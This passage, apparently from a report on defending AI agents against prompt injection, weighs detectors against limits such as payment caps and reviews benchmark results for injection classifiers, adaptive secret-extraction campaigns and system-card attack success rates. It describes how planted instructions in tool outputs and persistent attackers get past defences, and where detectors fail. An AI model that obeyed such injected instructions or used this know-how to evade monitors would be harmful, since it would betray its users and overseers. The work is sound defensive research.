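An expected loss of £50,000 a month doesn't mean that the company loses £50,000 every month. In some months nothing gets through, and in others two or three documents do. If each of *n* attempts has the same chance *m* of getting past the detector, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If a detector misses 10% of hostile documents, and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Cutting the miss rate to 1% lowers that chance to just under 10%, but sending a hundred documents raises it back to 63%. An attacker can cancel a tenfold improvement in the detector by sending ten times as many documents, which may take very little effort.

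If the first successful attack takes everything worth taking, later ones add no further loss, so the expected loss is *S* multiplied by the chance of at least one success. In the example, that is about £32,600 instead of £50,000.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Resending the same document may gain the attacker nothing if the classifier gives the same answer each time. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

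### Why most alarms are false

The classifier in the example flags nine hostile documents and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its alarms are real, even though it classifies 99% of harmless documents correctly. Harmless documents are so much more common that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real detections. Ignoring how common each kind of document is is called the base-rate fallacy.

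*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes software that searches computer logs for break-ins at a small hypothetical site with 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the site gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so about 2% of alarms are real. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

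Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the invoice classifier's miss rate fell from 10% to 1%, only about 9% of its alarms would be real. With the miss rate still at 10%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real.

The effect of the false alarms depends on how flagged documents are handled. If the software holds back every one, about 100 harmless documents arrive late or not at all. If a manager reviews them, a hundred or so alarms a month is not much work, but the manager will learn that nearly all of them are false. Suppose the manager then wrongly clears three of the nine hostile documents that the classifier caught. Those three reach the agent, along with the one the classifier missed, so the combined miss rate is 40% and the expected loss is £200,000.

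Axelsson cites studies of plant operators suggesting that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Burglars have long known to approach an alarmed building during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

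### Where the next pound should go

Suppose the company has a fixed budget and spends *x* on detection and *y* on limits. The miss rate *m*(*x*) falls as *x* rises, and the mean damage *S*(*y*) falls as *y* rises. The derivative *m*′(*x*) is the change in the miss rate from one more pound spent on detection, and *S*′(*y*) is the change in mean damage from one more pound spent on limits.

Another pound on detection saves *N* × |*m*′(*x*)| × *S*(*y*). Another pound on limits saves *N* × *m*(*x*) × |*S*′(*y*)|. If the first amount is larger, the company should move a pound from limits to detection, and if the second is larger, it should move a pound the other way. At the best split the two amounts are equal. Dividing both by *N* × *m*(*x*) × *S*(*y*) gives the rule:

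|*m*′(*x*)| / *m*(*x*) = |*S*′(*y*)| / *S*(*y*)

The last pound spent on detection should reduce the miss rate by the same proportion as the last pound spent on limits reduces the damage. The number of hostile inputs affects how much the company should spend in total, but not how to split a given budget.

The rule is about proportions, so percentage points can mislead. Cutting a miss rate from 2% to 1% halves the loss, just as cutting it from 50% to 25% does.

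Suppose that spending *x* thousand pounds on detection divides the miss rate by (1 + *x*), and spending *y* thousand on limits divides the damage by (1 + *y*)². The company starts with a 10% miss rate and damage of £50,000, and has £4,000 a month to spend. Under the rule, it spends £1,000 on detection and £3,000 on limits. The miss rate falls to 5% and the damage to £3,125, for an expected loss of about £1,560. The expected loss would be about £1,850 with an even split, £2,000 if the company spent everything on limits, and £10,000 if it spent everything on detection.

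The rule finds the best split only if the proportional gains shrink as spending grows. Suppose every £1,000 spent on detection cut the miss rate by 20%, and every £1,000 spent on limits cut the damage by 30%, however much the company had already spent. The company should then spend the whole budget on limits rather than split it.

Each kind of barrier also reduces the money the other saves. Improving the classifier from a 10% to a 1% miss rate saves £45,000 a month without a cap, but only £450 with the £500 cap. A company that already has good limits or an excellent detector should therefore hesitate before spending heavily on the other.

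### Mistakes with no attacker

Agents also do harm when nobody is attacking them. The calendar agent that disclosed a medical appointment is one case, and an assistant that misreads a decimal point and overpays a supplier is another. If an agent makes *F* harmful mistakes of this kind a month, and they cost as much on average as attacks do, the formula becomes:

expected loss = (*N* × *m* + *F*) × *S*

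A classifier that looks for hostile text does not reduce *F*, whereas a payment cap limits the loss whatever caused the payment. If the invoice assistant makes one such mistake a month, its expected loss rises to £100,000. A perfect classifier would only halve that, but the £500 cap would reduce it to £1,000.

The allocation rule changes too. The proportional fall in the miss rate now counts only in proportion to the share of harm that comes from attacks:

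[*N* × *m* / (*N* × *m* + *F*)] × |*m*′(*x*)| / *m*(*x*) = |*S*′(*y*)| / *S*(*y*)

With one mistake a month, the best split of the £4,000 budget is about £140 for detection, instead of £1,000, and the rest for limits.

This probably overstates the case for limits. A mistake may cost less than an attack, because an attacker will choose the largest payment available, while an honest mistake may be small. Some detectors also catch mistakes. For example, a manager who checks amounts before approving payments can notice an overpayment whether or not an attacker caused it. The correction applies in full only to detectors that look specifically for attacks.

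### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists have studied a version of this choice since 1972, when *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) divided precautions into two kinds. Self-protection, such as stronger locks, makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance, such as sprinklers, makes it smaller. Both examples come from *Prevention and precaution* (Courbage, Rey and Treich, 2013).

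In the formula above, lowering *m* is self-protection and lowering *S* is self-insurance. This distinction only loosely matches the one between detecting and limiting barriers, because some limiting barriers are self-protection. A lock makes burglary less likely without recognising burglars, and removing an agent's payment tool makes a fraudulent payment impossible without recognising fraud.

The economists' main addition is to consider people who care about risk as well as average losses. Someone with wealth *w* who faces a loss *L* with probability *p* and spends *c* on precautions ends up with *w* − *c* − *L* if the loss occurs and *w* − *c* if it doesn't. Self-insurance reduces *L* enough to leave them with more money if the loss occurs, though they have less if it doesn't. Self-protection makes the loss less likely but leaves them with less money whether or not it occurs.

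Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, illustrates this with someone who has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. The person can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35%. The average outcome is 135 and the variance is the same with or without the precaution, but the worst outcome is 100 without it and 70 with it. Peter shows that people who particularly dislike risk at the bottom of the range of outcomes will refuse the precaution.

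Courbage and colleagues explain that, in the standard model, people who are more averse to risk always buy more self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, but don't always buy more self-protection, which makes a loss less likely. A better classifier is a form of self-protection, since it makes a £50,000 loss rarer without reducing its size. A cautious company therefore has an extra reason to favour limits that shrink the loss.

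Two qualifications weaken this for agents. First, when the probability of a loss is low enough, greater risk aversion raises spending on self-protection too, and many companies will rarely see a successful attack. Second, the result for self-insurance assumes that the self-insurance works. If it might fail, a cautious person may buy less of it, because the worst outcome is then to pay for the precaution and still suffer the full loss. Courbage and colleagues point out that self-insurance is only really tested when the loss happens. A company that has never restored a file from its backup doesn't know whether the backup works, but could find out by doing a practice restoration.

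### How much to spend in total

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of security budgets. The model multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that an attack succeeds and the loss if it does. This is close to *N* × *m* × *S*, with a single possible attack in place of *N*. Each additional dollar of spending reduces the chance that an attack succeeds by less than the one before, so a company should spend until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

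Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of functions relating spending to an attack's chance of success, the best investment is never more than about 37% (1/*e*) of the expected loss without it. In the invoice example, the company should stop at about £3,600 a month, or 7% of the original £50,000, because further spending would cost more than it saved.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is too firm when it applies the ceiling to controls on agents' actions and concludes that spending on them should not exceed about a third of the expected harm. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds beyond their families of functions, and they assumed that new protection has no fixed cost. Many limits do have a fixed cost, since a company either builds a sandbox or doesn't. If a sandbox costs £30,000 and prevents an expected loss of £50,000, it is worth building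 even though it costs 60% of that loss.

A less famous result in the same paper may be more useful here. In one of the two families, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the best investment is nothing. For example, with a potential loss of $400,000 and particular assumptions about the productivity of spending, a company should spend nothing if the chance of a breach is below about 10% or above about 70%. So if attackers get past a detector most of the time and improving it is expensive, the money may do more good elsewhere.

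Gordon and Loeb hold the size of the loss fixed, so their model doesn't cover how to divide a budget between detection and limits. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) provides some indirect guidance. In its model, spending on defence lowers the probability of a breach, and the best amount for each unit of AI deployed is √(λθ) − 1, where λ is the size of a breach loss and θ is the capability of the AI. If λθ is 9, a company should buy two units of defence for each unit of AI. A limit that cut the breach loss by three quarters would reduce λθ to 2.25 and the best spending to half a unit. In this model, the best spending on defence rises with the capability of the AI, and limits offset part of the increase.

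### Multiplying barriers together

So far *m* has stood for all the detecting barriers combined. Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to work it out for several barriers in a row. The Center for Chemical Process Safety published the first book on the method in 2001. AIChE's *LOPA — A Valuable Risk-Reduction Tool* describes it as a simplified technique that relies on order-of-magnitude estimates.

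Analysts take one cause and one consequence at a time and list the independent layers of protection between them. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed. Each hostile input is a demand on a detector, so the detector's miss rate is its probability of failure on demand. Analysts multiply the frequency of the cause by the failure probability of every layer and compare the result with a target.

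*LOPA* (King, 2015) works through a hazard with three causes that together occur 0.9 times a year. Three layers of protection fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, and the accident also requires a further condition, such as a spark, that is present half the time. Multiplying these figures gives 0.00045 accidents a year, or about one in 2,200 years. Although none of the layers is especially reliable, together they appear to make the accident very rare.

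King warns that such results often create a false sense of security. In one real assessment, the team gave a high-temperature alarm a failure probability of 0.1. The site's manual listed several checks for the operator to make after the alarm sounded, but no instruction to stop the heating. It also described the consequences as small, although the assessment allowed for up to 16 deaths. The operator had only a few minutes to act. King thought 1.0 a more reasonable figure. Likewise, human approval of an agent's payments shouldn't count as a barrier that works nine times in ten if the manager lacks the time or means to check the invoices.

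In another of King's examples, a team counted two alarms as separate layers. King would count them as one layer if both sounded in the same control room and the same person had to answer them, because an operator who is away from the desk will miss both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several barriers at once.

For two barriers that judge the same input, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact probability that both fail:

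*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. If the failures are independent, *ρ* is zero and the miss rates simply multiply. Suppose the invoice company adds a second classifier that also misses 10% of hostile documents:

| Correlation between failures | Hostile documents that pass both | Expected loss per month |
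|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | £5,000 |
| 0.30 | 3.7% | £18,500 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | £38,750 |
| 1 | 10% | £50,000 |

The middle rows use correlations from an earlier study that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes. The earlier study found correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 in all fifteen pairs of defences it could measure. It covered jailbreaks in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules in a single message, so the figures may differ for injections against agents. At a correlation of 0.75, the second classifier still prevents more than a fifth of the loss, but a company that assumed independence would expect nine-tenths.

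Long before language models, Knight and Leveson measured this problem in multi-version programming, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a comparable test of twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. The models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the expected gain in reliability.

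The error from assuming that safeguards fail independently grows with the number of safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour safeguards that fail for different reasons over more reliable ones that fail together. The same reasoning supports combining a detector with a limit on what the agent can do before adding a second detector. Two classifiers may misclassify the same sentence, but a payment cap doesn't depend on wording. The classifier and the cap can still fail together if the assistant runs under an account that can change the settings of both, because an attacker who controls the assistant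 may be able to turn them off.

### Where the model breaks

Attackers choose both *N* and *m*, although the formula treats them as constants. They can look for the kind of document that a classifier handles worst, so a miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is likely to be too low. They can also attack when the manager has the most invoices to approve, such as on the last day of the quarter.

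Attackers also respond to what an attack is worth. If the attacker gains whatever the company loses, each attempt in the invoice example earns *m* × *S* on average, which is £5,000 without the cap and £50 with it. With the cap, an attack that costs £100 to prepare is not worth making unless the attacker can raise the miss rate above 20%. Good barriers of either kind can therefore reduce *N* too, though this doesn't apply to attackers who want to cause disruption or read the company's mail.

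Economic models that include the attacker's response can give quite different advice. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers a defender who divides a fixed budget between detection and prevention. Below a certain level of attacker capability, the best plan spends something on each. Above it, the best plan spends nothing on detection, because detection in this model deflects attacks in a way that makes extreme losses more likely. The result depends on that deflection, and prevention in the model is not the same as a limiting barrier. Still, the result shows that a stronger attacker is not always a reason to spend more on monitoring.

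*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can invest in discovery or repair and an attacker who reacts to both. Faster repair can reduce the total time systems spend compromised, even if compromises are just as frequent. Similarly, detection that comes too late to prevent an attack can still lower *S*. With the daily payment cap, noticing an attack on day two instead of day twenty saved £9,000.

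Averages also hide extreme losses. Suppose the mean damage of £50,000 comes from a 1% chance of losing £5 million and a 99% chance of losing nothing. With one missed document a month, the company has about an 11% chance of a £5 million loss in any year. The better classifier reduces this to about 1.2%, which may still be too high if such a loss would close the company. A strict payment cap rules out losing that much through payments. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model for a related reason, since a company that could be ruined won't base its decision on the average loss.

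Limits also reduce the useful work an agent can do, which the formula leaves out. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly secure and completely useless. A payment cap causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose 80 genuine invoices a month are over £500, ten of those are over £5,000, and a manager whose time costs £40 an hour takes ten minutes to pay each invoice above the cap by hand. A £500 cap then costs about £533 a month in the manager's time, and a £5,000 cap costs about £67.

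With a 10% miss rate, the £500 cap is clearly better: it costs £1,033 a month, including the expected loss, against £5,067 for the looser cap. With a 1% miss rate, the looser cap is slightly cheaper, at £567 against £583. Better detection can pay for itself partly by letting a company relax its limits.

### When detection is the better buy

Under the allocation rule, the next pound should go to detection if it would cut the miss rate by a larger proportion than the same pound spent on limits would cut the damage. This is likely for a company with no detector, since an ordinary classifier may stop most crude attacks cheaply. It is also likely where limits are already tight, or where a tighter limit would block work the agent needs to do, as with the recruiter's CV-screening model.

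The invoice example also favoured limits by assuming that all the damage came from payments. The email assistant can leak documents and delete files too. Suppose that £30,000 of the £50,000 mean damage comes from false payments, £15,000 from leaks and £5,000 from deleted files. A £500 cap on payments then reduces the mean damage only to £20,500, which is also the expected monthly loss with one missed document a month. The better classifier reduces the expected monthly loss further, to £5,000, because it reduces all three kinds of damage.

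A separate limit for each kind of damage might work even better, but leaks have no natural equivalent of a spending cap. Nobody can undo a leak, and attackers who can no longer profit from payments may turn to leaks instead. If the company has already capped payments, the better classifier would still save about £18,450 a month, compared with £450 when payments were the only danger.

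## Experiments on detectors and trained resistance

The miss rates in those calculations were invented. Experiments measure actual miss rates, but the results can vary widely between tests. One detector caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2% in another. To use such a figure, a company needs to know which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and how many false alarms they accepted.

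### What each defence has to recognise

An input classifier reads text before the agent does and scores how likely it is to be hostile. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the text or asks a person what to do. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

The simplest classifiers search for hand-written patterns. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) explains that they are fast and precise on familiar wording but miss paraphrases and attacks in other languages. Some tools compare new text with stored examples of past attacks, and miss attacks unlike any of those examples. Others use small language models trained on labelled examples. These handle paraphrases better but often flag harmless text about prompt injection, such as a security newsletter.

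Munirathinam, who develops a detector called prompt-shield, tested its hand-written patterns alone on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. They caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler attacks without such wording. Attackers can evade a detector much more often if they know what it looks for. Another prompt-shield detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of the 20 once the attacker knew how it scored text.

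Trained resistance works inside the agent's own model, which has to recognise both where an instruction came from and whether the user wants it followed. For example, a model that ignored every instruction in a file couldn't help a user who asked it to install a program by following the steps in the program's manual.

A filter on outgoing text can be much simpler. It can compare each message with a list of known secrets, such as passwords and account numbers, and block any message that contains one. It only has to match strings of characters, whatever the attacker wrote to the agent. Filtering is far harder if it also has to catch confidential information that has been paraphrased.

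### Fifteen detectors on an agent's own inputs

Developers often choose an input classifier by its score on public benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) tested whether those scores predict how a classifier performs inside an agent.

Liu used three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles office work, travel, banking and chat messages. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers, some with attacks inserted. For the two agent benchmarks, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task, without any language model, and recorded the tools' outputs. This produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks. Liu then planted attacks in the simulated data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output hostile if it had changed. The tests included 432 hostile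 outputs from AgentDojo, 584 from τ-bench and 2,435 hostile texts from BIPIA.

The fifteen detectors date from 2023 to 2026 and include two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless text in the same test, then measured how many attacks it caught. The 1% limit matters because one false alarm can stop a whole task, and an agent reads several tool outputs per task, about 3.5 on average in AgentDojo. At 1% per output, false alarms would stop about 3% of tasks.

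| Detector | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms at the default threshold | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false alarms | τ-bench attacks caught at 1% false alarms | BIPIA attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
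| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

The best detectors are useful. Horizon-Labs missed 18% of the attacks in AgentDojo and none in τ-bench, so the 10% miss rate in the invoice example was realistic for a good detector facing fixed attacks. But a company that chose the detector with the best results on BIPIA would have ended up with PIGuard, which missed 98% of the attacks in AgentDojo.

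At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 0% and more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a one-line message confirming a password change. Tests on ordinary prose don't reveal this problem. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30% of the tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% of those in τ-bench.

Horizon-Labs flagged only 0.7% of harmless outputs in τ-bench, but at that rate about nine in ten of the invoice company's alarms would still be false.

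Liu also asked two general-purpose models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to judge whether each output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. Unlike most of the detectors, these models were given the user's request. They caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best detectors caught, and needed more computation for each output.

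### Why a good score does not carry over

Liu compared the detectors' rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Rankings by false-alarm rate were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. A company can therefore learn more from someone else's agent about a detector's false alarms than about its misses.

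The training data explains much of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete texts from BIPIA. Liu's main test used only BIPIA attacks that were not in the training data, but these came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables. PIGuard's high score therefore shows that it can recognise attacks similar to those it was trained on.

PIGuard gained no such advantage from attacks it had seen in training. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as part of a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing attacks it had seen and 56% of those containing attacks it hadn't. Liu checked parts of Horizon-Labs' training data and found no attacks from any of the benchmarks. Horizon-Labs' developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results, and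 it came first on both agent benchmarks.

The layout of a tool's output also affects the scores. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate at its default threshold fell from 20% to 7%, and it caught about as many attacks. This is an easy improvement, but at a 1% false-alarm rate PIGuard still caught only 3% of the attacks.

Detectors also differ in the kinds of attack they catch. Attacks that asked for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to catch. Apart from PIGuard, no detector or judge caught more than 39% of them in BIPIA. One judge caught 69% of one group of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the agent answered the user's own question. Liu had asked the judges about actions, which may explain part of the gap. The candidate who hides text in a CV also wants to change an answer, and limits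 on the agent's tools were little help there. A recruiter would need a detector that recognises altered answers, such as Sheltron, which caught 87% of such attacks.

Liu advises companies to test detectors on the outputs of their own agents. The published figures are somewhat generous because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless text used for the test. A company would have to choose its threshold in advance. All the attacks were also fixed, rather than adapted to the detectors. Munirathinam recounts that in 2025 Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences with adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

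### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against an attacker that learned from its failures. They put three secrets, including an access token, in the chatbot's standing instructions. The attacker, also running on Gemini, wrote ten attacks per round. Software scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the instructions it revealed, and the attacker developed the most successful attempts further in the next round.

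The researchers compared nine configurations using more than 20,000 attacks. Each long campaign continued until a response scored at least 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets, or until round 500.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Full disclosure in round 9 |
| Screening of the user's text by a list of patterns and a model | Broke in round 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | Broke in round 49 |
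| Markers around the user's text | Broke in round 84 |
| Labels that rank the developer's instructions above the user's text | Broke in round 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | Broke in round 277 |
| All of these defences together | Small leaks in 23 of 5,000 attacks |
| A filter on the chatbot's responses | No recorded leaks |
| All of these defences and the filter | No recorded leaks |

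The filter was ordinary software outside the model, and it blocked any response that contained text from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues tested it in six runs of 5,000 attacks each, three with the filter alone and three with the other defences, and recorded no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, but six runs make 30,000.

They conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. This is true of each defence alone, but the combination without the filter did much better. In 5,000 attacks, the chatbot revealed fragments of its instructions but none of the three secrets. Its worst response scored 0.1, and revealing a single secret would have scored 0.3. The defences failed within 277 rounds when used separately but lasted 500 when combined, which suggests that an attack that beat one often failed against another.

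Short tests missed most of these weaknesses. After 25 rounds, the worst response from the chatbot with security rules at both ends of its prompt scored 0.05. By round 277, the worst score had reached 0.95. Scores usually stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a company that stopped testing early would have had little warning.

Deep and colleagues also tested three models with their normal safety settings and no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never disclosed its full instructions, and took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one response. Each model acted as its own attacker, so Claude's higher round count could reflect a stronger defence, a weaker attack or both.

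The results apply only loosely to the email assistant. The attacks came from the chatbot's user instead of from tool results, and the researchers switched off Gemini's built-in safety filters for the main tests. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The way they measured leaks partly explains why the filter did so much better than the other defences.

### Secrets that a filter cannot match exactly

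The scoring software searched for exact text, just as the filter did. If the chatbot had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have let the response through and the scoring software would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their test shows that an attacker who controls the model's words can't get an exact copy past an ordinary software filter, but it doesn't show how much information left in other forms.

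How much this matters depends on the secret. A password or account number has a fixed form, so a filter that searches for the exact text stops the most direct leaks, although a model can still spell it out or encode it. Much of what the email assistant reads can be worded in many ways. For example, if the manager's emails show that the company is about to lose its largest customer, the assistant could reveal this without repeating a sentence from any of them.

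A filter has to judge meaning to catch such a leak, which usually requires another language model with its own misses and false alarms. Deep and colleagues suggest adding such a filter on top of exact matching and running it where the user can't influence it. This is difficult because the filter must read the agent's message, and an attacker who controls the agent can influence that message.

They also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts wherever possible. Ordinary software can hold a password and log in on the agent's behalf, so the model never sees the password and can't reveal it in any form. This limits access and doesn't depend on recognising a leak. The manager's correspondence can't be kept out of the prompt, because the assistant has to read the emails to do its job. A list of approved recipients would still work, however the message is worded.

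### What developers report about current models

Developers publish tests of trained resistance in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July, covers agents that write code, operate a computer's graphical interface and use a web browser. For code and computer use, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each scenario. For the browser, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts at each scenario.

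Anthropic ran the tests with and without safeguards outside the model. Its probes inspect tool results and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. For the browser tests, it used "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table shows the results when the model reasons at length before acting.

| Setting | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
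|---|---|---|---|
| Code | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Code | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 resisted these attacks far better than Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. Without safeguards, 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded in the coding test and 31.5% in the browser test. Part of the improvement in the coding test may be due to the test's design, because the attacker had practised on earlier models before attacking Opus 5.

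The probes stopped about two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5 in the coding test, and about half in the computer-use test. They were less useful for Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. The share of attempts that succeeded against it in the coding test fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance.

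The browser results are the best evidence here for adding detectors outside the model. Auto mode cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, and against Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero. With these safeguards, models that were easy to attack resisted attacks about as well as models that were hard to attack. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, having no successes would still be compatible with attacks working in about 2% of such scenarios. The zeros would also be stronger evidence if the attackers had practised against auto mode as well as against the model, but the card doesn't specify whether they did. The tables give only attack success rates, so they don't show how much legitimate work the safeguards interrupted.

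Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 too.

The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Some of these may be in text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the model's handling of such text among the changes in behaviour that developers should allow for. A model can learn to distrust instructions in tool results because the software labels those results. But if a user pastes a stranger's email into a message, the software labels the stranger's instructions as the user's.

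### Repeated attempts and weak spots

The Opus 5 card also includes a comparison with other companies' models on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making a payment. The organisers collected attacks from a competition and kept 1,130 that worked well across different models. Anthropic reports the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

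This lets us check the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*, where *m* is now the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes for all three models. Rounding doesn't explain the gap for Opus 5, because even a true rate of 0.15% would lead to 2.2% after 15 attempts. A better explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose every success against Opus 5 came from one of the 28 scenarios. Attacks in that scenario would have to succeed 5.6% of the time to produce an average of 0.2%. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts there succeeds would then be 58%, and the average over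 all 28 scenarios would be 2.1%, very close to the reported figure.

The computer-use test shows the same effect directly. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios, where attacks worked about 7.5% of the time. If every attempt had had the same 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about nine scenarios.

The lower average is therefore only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can try many tasks will concentrate on the one where the agent is weak. A company whose agent mostly does that task faces a much higher risk than the average. When choosing a model, the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack is as important as the share of attempts that succeeded.

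On this benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic, a competitor, made these measurements, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the public versions of the others may have included some. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent versions of Google's Gemini.

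Resistance has improved quickly. In 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. These figures come from an older Gray Swan benchmark, so they show the direction of change but not its exact size. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark because its models scored at or near the best possible result.

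Models may do well on a benchmark only because its attacks are out of date. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues found that a sufficiently capable automated attacker could still reliably make frontier models follow instructions in tool results, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks.

### From a success rate to an expected loss

A success rate is the chance that an attack works once the agent has encountered it. Anthropic's browser test uses only scenarios in which the agent sees an attack, but in ordinary use an agent may read thousands of pages without encountering one. The expected damage therefore depends on the success rate multiplied by the number of attacks the agent reads and the damage each success causes, and none of these experiments measures the last two.

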